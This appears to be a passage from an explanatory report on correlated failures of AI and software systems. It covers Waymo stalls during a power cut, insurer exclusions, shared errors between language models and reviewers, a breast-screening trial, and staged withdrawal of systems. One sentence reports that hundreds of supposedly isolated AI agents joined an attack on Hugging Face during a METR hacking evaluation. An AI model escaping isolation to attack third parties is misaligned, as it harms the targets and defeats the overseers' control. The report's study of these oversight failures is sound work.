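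Stalled Waymo cars also blocked seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its staff recorded far fewer cases than occurred because they were busy keeping services running. It also acknowledges that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption, and that its records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the power cut from those of the cars. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to automated vehicles. The three fire department cases are stronger evidence than the overall count because each can be traced to a particular car that was in the way.

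By 30 January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. It has also given hotline staff more training. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network could overload the same assistants in a different way.

### Why the crash rate barely changes

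A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds no crashes or miles to the fleet's record, so it doesn't change the crash rate. The 24 recorded entries into freeway work zones and closed lanes add miles but no reported crashes, so they count as safe driving in a crash rate. The only known collision between vehicles in the table of recalls is the one at the junction with the police officer.

This omission matters because the missing harm may not always be small. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance. Using the federal crash costs for lorries and buses, a death caused by the delay would have counted as much as about 46 injury crashes. Waymo's driving in the Bay Area has avoided between 80 and 500 injury crashes, depending on the human baseline. Two such deaths would cancel out the lower estimate, and eleven would cancel out the higher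 one. The comparison is rough because it leaves out any deaths that Waymo's cars may have prevented. But a city that expects a major earthquake has good reason to ask how a larger fleet would behave in one.

Stoppages would measure this kind of harm better than crashes, and California already requires companies to report them, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stoppages on the night of the power cut and said that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo released the total three weeks later as a voluntary exception. SFMTA wants the commission to publish the number, length and location of all stoppages, so that cities can see which roads and fire stations are at risk.

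### Shared defects and shared triggers

A shared defect does not by itself make copies fail at the same time. All 3,067 cars had the school-bus defect, but each could fail only when it met a school bus, so the incidents were scattered over weeks and across cities. The power cut affected hundreds of cars in one evening, even though each car was following a reasonable rule. The seven construction-zone entries on 18 May involved both a shared defect and closures that several cars met on the same day. A year's record may contain no shared trigger, as in the example of the invented fleet.

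All Boeing 737 MAX aircraft shared a defect in their flight-control software, but it was triggered separately on each aircraft. A false reading from a single sensor could make the software repeatedly push the nose down. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the defect could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it was not fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, regulators grounded the worldwide fleet of nearly 400 aircraft, and US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX again for 20 months.

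On 19 July 2024, many Windows computers crashed because their CrowdStrike software had the same defect and received the same update, which triggered it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to the company's analysis, its program supplied 20 values to a component that could try to read 21. The mismatch did no harm for months, until the update included a rule that used the missing value. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

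Software agents can also act together by communicating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills.

### What insurers will not cover

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the danger that one cause will lead to many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $150 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and one fault could affect them all, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a year like that.

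Parametrix, a company that models losses from computer failures, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

Insurers have since begun to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

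Some insurers told the newspaper that the outputs of AI models were too unpredictable to price. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon was more concerned about losses that occur together. He said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 simultaneous claims caused by one AI supplier's mistake.

These exclusions are weak evidence about how often AI causes harm. Insurers may refuse a risk because they have no record of past losses to base a price on, even if the average loss would turn out to be small. Some still sell limited cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a start-up called Armilla that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. QBE offered cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, but capped it at 2.5% of the policy's total limit.

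Chubb dealt most directly with accumulation by agreeing to cover some AI risks but excluding "widespread" incidents, such as a fault in one model that affects many clients at once. Under terms like these, a shop could claim if an error in its chatbot cost it money, but not if the same error also hit thousands of other businesses.

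## Does a second model or a human reviewer catch the first model's errors?

A common safeguard against an AI system's errors is to have another model or a person review its output. The reviewer usually catches many of the errors, but often fewer than expected from the reviewer's own accuracy, because the reviewer and the first model tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of cases, and harm follows only if both are wrong. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, so adding the second model cuts harmful errors in 10,000 cases from 500 to 25. An identical copy of the first model would mostly repeat its mistakes, so adding it might hardly reduce harmful errors. The reduction from a different model or a human reviewer usually falls between these two.

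### Why hard cases defeat both checkers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some cases are harder than others. Imagine a large number of programmers who each write a program for the same task without consulting one another. The difficulty of a case, θ (theta), is the share of their programs that would fail on it. If we pick two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on that case is θ × θ. Averaging over all cases gives:

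chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what we would get by assuming independence. The second is an extra risk that comes entirely from differences in difficulty.

Suppose nine cases in ten are easy, with a difficulty of 1%, and the rest are hard, with a difficulty of 41%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%, as before, and the variance is 0.0144. So:

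chance that both fail = 0.05² + 0.0144 = 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169

Both programs now fail on 169 of 10,000 cases, and 168 of those are hard cases. If the failures were independent, the total would be about one-seventh as large, and the second program would prevent 95% of the harmful errors instead of about two-thirds. Although nobody copied anyone else's work, the failures would be independent only if every case were equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

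Taking a majority vote among more programs helps less than expected for the same reason. In one example with made-up case difficulties, a single program fails on 2 cases in 10,000. A vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but if their failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Voting can even make failure more likely on some cases. If 60% of programs would fail on a case, a program picked at random has a 40% chance of getting it right, but a vote among many programs will almost certainly be wrong.

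### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

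Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests. A program from California failed on all 323 of them, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand tests overall.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180 degrees.

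A second program would still have been very useful. According to the published counts, a randomly chosen program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. The second program was right on about 98% of the tests that the first one failed. But if failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on only 0.36 tests in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of joint failure by a factor of about 36.

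The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software, or that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its findings. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, joint failures would be too rare to count in any experiment.

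### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. Language models have made it so cheap that people are experimenting with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Developers also use one language model to check another's answers. Both practices work best when the models make different mistakes.

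A second model or a human reviewer often misses the first model's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

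Any check that compares answers will miss errors that match. If two models are both wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them, the comparison will flag the other 40, but the 60 shared errors will look like confirmed answers.

Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

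Models also tend to favour similar models when they grade free-text answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of answers from 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this is deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate. But the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

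Goel and colleagues found that, across more than 100 openly available models, mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar effect in ordinary software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. As mistakes become more similar, a second model catches a smaller share of the errors the first model still makes. Joint failures may not become more common, though, because better models fail less often.

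These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, including some from 2026, and looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together than separately. They also compressed shuffled versions of the text to correct for how often each character appears.

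Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the answers' meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared wrong answers. This correlation is too weak to identify a safe pair of models, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

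### How much agreement is too much?

To say that two models agree too often, we need to know how often they should agree. In the example with easy and hard cases, two programs fail together on 169 of 10,000 cases. If we know only that each program is wrong 5% of the time, we expect 25 joint failures and conclude that their failures are strongly correlated. But if we also know which cases are hard, we expect 169 and find no unexplained correlation.

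Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to the results of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they added question difficulty to the statistical baseline, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative. The objection carries extra weight because Nikhil Garg worked on one of the studies being criticised.

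However, researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so the result depends on which models they include. When OpenAI's models were analysed alone, their errors seemed uncorrelated, because any question they all missed looked hard. Their errors looked correlated again once the analysis included other companies' models that could answer some of those questions. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement between models.

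Researchers concluded that the 72 leading models in one dataset are too alike to show whether the correlation between their errors is real. In a more varied set of 451 models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, which they consider evidence that some of the correlation is real.

The choice of baseline can affect other kinds of error too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they were otherwise unrelated. Much of the 0.77 could come from events that were hard to predict.

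Safety depends first on how often both checkers fail together, which is the same whatever baseline we choose. The two programs in the example fail together 169 times whether we attribute the failures to hard cases or to a common origin. The explanation matters when we look for a remedy. Replacing one model with a differently trained one may help if the two share a weakness because they learned from the same data, but it won't help if the case is hard for every model.

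### The same person turned down everywhere

An average error rate also does not show who bears the errors. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse 1 creditworthy applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Each bank's error rate is 10% either way, so an audit of one bank would not reveal the difference.

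Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this kind of dependence on one system "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains, the earlier paper showed that a shared scoring system can be the best choice for each employer or lender individually and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent methods would.

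In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring the effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For the three banks with one model, the ratio is 100 ÷ 1 = 100. They also found evidence that systems built from shared components are more likely to fail the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were rejected in error. Even so, using different models did not give applicants 20 independent chances.

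Some applicants gain from monoculture, because a person one firm likes will often get several offers to choose from. Those who lose out may be people missing from the training data. Cohen and colleagues describe a small group of qualified people whom every model rejects because the models' shared training data included none of them. If the group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and it takes a sample of about 4,600 to reduce that chance to 1%. Training more models on the same sample cannot add the missing information.

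### Pairing a person with a machine

A human reviewer could do better than a second model by finding different cases hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Their result applies equally well to a machine and a person:

chance that both fail = machine's average failure rate × person's average failure rate + covariance of the two difficulties

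The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair is safer than it would be if the two erred independently.

We can measure how far two checkers' mistakes overlap with error consistency, which is a statistic called Cohen's kappa applied to errors. Two checkers agree on a case, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong:

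expected agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they find the same cases hard, as in the earlier example, they agree on 93.4%, and their error consistency is 0.30 (0.029 ÷ 0.095).

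| Second checker, wrong on 5% of cases | Both wrong, per 10,000 cases | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on the same cases as the first | 500 | 1 |
| Finds the same cases hard | 169 | 0.30 |
| Fails independently | 25 | 0 |
| Finds different cases hard | 9 | −0.03 |

In the last row, each checker is wrong on 41% of its own hard cases and 1% of the rest, and no case is hard for both. All four checkers have the same accuracy, so we could not choose among them by testing accuracy alone.

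Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency for comparing people with image-recognition systems in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The systems made very similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only a little more than expected by chance. On that evidence, a person would catch more of such a system's errors than a second system of equal accuracy would. However, the systems were much older than today's, and the pictures showed everyday objects.

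Language models may resemble people more closely, because they learn from what people have written. Spiro compared the models' forecasting biases with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five data points are too few to establish much. If a reviewer does share a model's misconceptions, though, they won't notice when the model repeats them.

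### A randomised trial of breast screening

The best evidence about people and machines working together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, the system scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which reduced the number of readings by 44%.

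Jessie Gommers, Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next scheduled screening. Some are tumours that radiologists missed, and others grew after the scan.

| MASAI trial | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
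| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers had set out to show.

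AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers in groups of almost equal size. This is strong evidence that a machine and a person can together find cancers that two people would miss. How much the women benefited is less clear. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Finding them leads to unnecessary treatment and also raises the share of cancers found at screening. Even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its share would have been 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the other group.

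Each woman's procedure was chosen at random, so the two groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else, apart from chance differences. The large difference in cancers found must therefore be an effect of the procedure. The driving data cannot establish cause in this way, so researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers have to approximate randomisation by matching streets, vehicles and times of day.

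The trial answers the question for groups but not for individual cases. Under Tian and Pearl's bounds, two radiologists might have found anywhere from none to all of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the scan, because the women in the AI group got both.

The results may not apply everywhere. The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The human baseline would also be different in countries where only one radiologist reads each scan. The trial followed women for a single round of screening and did not measure deaths.

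### When the reviewer follows the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may not check it independently because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This bias can affect reviewers on their first day, long before they lose any skill.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a rating for each scan, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

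| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was correct | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so a test without AI errors would have shown almost no difference between them. When the AI was wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

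Such a bias can undo more than half the benefit of a second checker. If a machine is wrong on 500 of 10,000 cases and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of those 500, 25 errors get through. If the reviewer is wrong on 54% of them, as the very experienced radiologists were, about 270 get through. Those radiologists were in an experiment, however, where the AI was wrong far more often than a useful system would be, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but they could also make reviewers trust the AI more.

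Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues (2004) studied breast cancers that a detection program had failed to mark. People who read the scans with the program's output missed more of these cancers than people who read them without it, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as a sign that the scan was clear.

The benefits of a machine can outweigh the harm from automation bias. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the AI's scores and marks, so the trial's results include any harm from over-reliance, and AI-supported screening still found more cancers. Spiro also tested whether AI models influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved no closer to the models' forecasts than new evidence could explain. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as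 small as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and did much better than the models.

An operator who relies on human review needs to know what share of the machine's errors the reviewers catch, which may be very different from their accuracy on ordinary cases. The operator can measure this by slipping known errors into the reviewers' normal work, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the machine's real ones. If they are easier, the test will overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

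## Can the harm be undone and the system withdrawn?

Reversibility involves three questions: whether anyone can repair the harm, whether the operator can correct or withdraw the system, and whether people could take the task back. The answers can differ for the same system. A company can take its robotaxis off the road within hours, but that doesn't undo any deaths they have already caused, and the city can manage without them only if enough people can still do the driving.

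| Failure | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can the operator withdraw the system? | Can people take the task back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Some injuries heal, but a death is final | Yes, within hours | Yes, as long as most people still drive |
| Software misses tumours on scans | Partly, if doctors reread the scans in time | Yes, the hospital can switch it off | Only with enough practised radiologists |
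| A software agent pays the wrong accounts | Usually, if someone notices quickly | Yes, by cutting off its access | Yes, while the company still has clerks |

Withdrawal is hardest for language models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

### What it is worth to be able to change course

Economists first worked out the value of reversibility for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable whose future value is uncertain. Building now rules out preserving the land later, whereas waiting keeps both choices open. The extra benefit of keeping them open is called option value:

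option value = average value of the best later choice, made after learning the facts − value of the best later choice, made today

Option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. It is zero if the decision-maker learns nothing that could change the decision.

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) gives the example of a perennial wild relative of maize that grows in a remote part of Mexico. Breeding a perennial crop from it might be worth billions of dollars or nothing. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, the land should be developed now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than the option value, which is $328 million. The $3.1 billion would still be available if the land were developed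 later, so it is not a reason to develop now.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on development, since botanists can study a plant without clearing its habitat. But it is often impossible to learn how much harm an AI system does without using it, so the option worth keeping is the ability to stop.

### A two-year example

Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. A machine that could replace them has an 80% chance of causing 50 deaths a year and a 20% chance of causing 250, or 90 on average. One year of use shows which of the two rates is the true one.

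| Policy | Expected deaths, year 1 | Expected deaths, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment, withdrawn if the machine is bad | 90 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 | 150 |
| 10% pilot, then the better choice | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99 | 60 | 159 |
| Full deployment with no way back | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No deployment | 100 | 100 | 200 |

There is a 0.2 chance that the machine is bad, in which case withdrawing it would save 150 lives in the second year. The ability to withdraw it therefore saves an expected 30 lives, the difference between 180 and 150.

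Full deployment does better than the pilot because the machine is, on average, slightly safer than people, and the pilot holds back 90% of that benefit for a year. If the chance of a bad machine were above 0.25, the machine would be more dangerous than people on average, and the pilot would do better. At 0.3, full deployment would lead to 175 expected deaths and the pilot to 166. Both are below the 200 expected with no deployment, so it can be worth trying a machine even if it raises expected deaths in its first year, as long as someone can stop it.

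If nobody can withdraw the machine, the pilot is better even at the original odds. If the machines in the pilot also have to stay in use permanently, the pilot would result in 162 expected deaths, compared with 180 for full deployment.

The two policies also have different worst cases. If the machine turns out to be bad, reversible full deployment results in 350 deaths over the two years and the pilot in 215. If it is good, full deployment results in 100 deaths and the pilot in 145.

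The example assumes that we know the probabilities, that withdrawal is immediate, and that people drive as well as before when they take over again. Its most important assumption is that a pilot with a tenth of the traffic reveals the truth as reliably as full deployment would.

### When the pilot misses the danger

If deaths happened independently, a 10% pilot would usually be large enough to tell the good machine from the bad one, because there would be about 5 deaths with the good machine and 25 with the bad one. But the extra deaths might come from a shared failure that occurs only in a large fleet. During San Francisco's power cut, hundreds of Waymo cars sent requests to the same remote assistants. With a tenth as many cars and the same number of assistants, there might have been no backlog.

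Let *s* be the chance that the pilot exposes a bad machine, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. If full deployment follows unless the pilot exposes a problem, then:

expected deaths over two years = 189 − 30 × *s*

| Chance that the pilot exposes a bad machine | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 100% | 159 |
| 50% | 174 |
| 30% | 180 |
| 10% | 186 |
| 0% | 189 |

If the chance is below 30%, the pilot does worse than irreversible full deployment, because it delays the machine's average benefit by a year and provides too little information to make up for the delay.

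Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that has adopted the technology. A 10% pilot would have a 10% chance of exposing the bad machine and would result in 186 expected deaths, while reversible full deployment would still result in 150. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. If it can't, an intermediate level of adoption may be best. With this example's numbers, the best policy in Gans's model is to replace two-thirds of human driving in the first year, with about 177 expected deaths.

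Other harms take time to appear, however widely people use the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about risks as time passes, and finds that gradual adoption is best. Learning over time matters for shared faults because a larger fleet does not experience more ice storms or earthquakes per year. Suppose the bad machine causes 50 deaths a year in ordinary crashes and has a 1 in 5 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Its average is still 250 deaths a year, but even full deployment would have only a 1 in 5 chance of exposing the danger in the first year. The expected loss from reversible full deployment would rise from 150 to 174.

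*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use with learning over time. In its model, a firm decides how quickly to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator but may not bear all the harm it causes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can best protect society against the worst case with an adaptive speed limit, which caps growth in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A firm that has privately learned something worrying can still choose to go slower, which only helps society. But the proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be, and it relies on growth being irreversible, so a cap designed this way could be too strict for software that an operator can actually withdraw.

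A pilot is also worthless if its result can't affect later decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI, and in its model a pilot's only value is its effect on the later decision to deploy. If a city has already sold its buses to make way for robotaxis, a bad result may come too late to change its plans.

### One update for every copy

A company can correct thousands of copies of an AI system much faster than anyone could retrain the same number of people. Waymo had restricted all 3,791 cars affected by its flooding defect by the day one of them was swept away. Forty instructors, each retraining five human drivers a week, would need about 19 weeks to retrain 3,791 drivers.

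An update can also spread a fault to every copy, as happened with Waymo's school-bus defect and with the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers. By contrast, a driving instructor who teaches a bad habit harms only their own pupils' driving.

Engineers limit this risk by releasing updates in stages. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI systems, describes a typical procedure. Before release, an update needs a valid digital signature and evidence from regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It goes first to a small "canary" group of copies, then to a larger group, and finally to all of them, with measurements at each stage. If the results get worse, the release manager orders a rollback, which returns the copies to the previous approved version.

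Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to a thousand computers, many of them would have crashed within minutes. Waymo's school-bus fault would have been much harder to catch, because it led to only about one traffic citation per 1.3 million miles. A canary group of 1% of the fleet would have driven about 20,000 miles a week, so it would have averaged one citation about every 65 weeks.

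Rollback also requires a safe earlier version. Waymo's flooding defect may have been four years old, so going back one release would probably not have removed it. The company instead reduced the cars' operating domain, the places and conditions in which they may drive. Either fix works only if the deployed copies of the system can receive new instructions, which many of the computers crashed by CrowdStrike's update could not.

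Robotaxi companies also expand geographically in stages. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a first stage in a small area, often with a safety driver or remote human backup, then paid service, with approvals for one city or route at a time. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. Expanding this way limits the harm from unfamiliar streets but not the harm from a software release that reaches every city at once.

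Each update therefore needs its own safety checks. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) draws on ISO/TS 5083:2025, an international specification for automated driving. Its procedure for updating vehicles already in service includes an impact assessment, regression tests and a revised safety case.

### Who can order a system to stop?

An operator may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable system, so regulators need the power to force a withdrawal. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, although manufacturers start most recalls themselves. A robotaxi recall usually means updating cars that the company already controls, and it does not necessarily take them off the road. In the flooding recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that the law requires progress reports for about five years, with eight quarterly reports followed by three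 annual ones.

Governments can restrict or withdraw a system through the permits they issue. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets. Banning a system only where it has failed preserves its benefits elsewhere. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also lets the authorities vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

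These powers depend on a permit or on a manufacturer that the regulator can identify. Software agents generally don't need a permit to do office work, so in practice either the company that runs the model has to switch them off or the customer has to cut off their access.

Delay in withdrawing a system can increase the harm. In the two-year example, the bad machine kills 150 more people a year than human drivers do, or about three a week. If it took ten weeks to withdraw the machine after discovering the danger, about 29 more people would die.

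### Can people take the task back?

Withdrawing an AI system restores the old human baseline only if people still do the task as well as before. The most direct evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

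*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

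Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive without it.

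The study was not randomised, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at about the same time, on 1 January 2022. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

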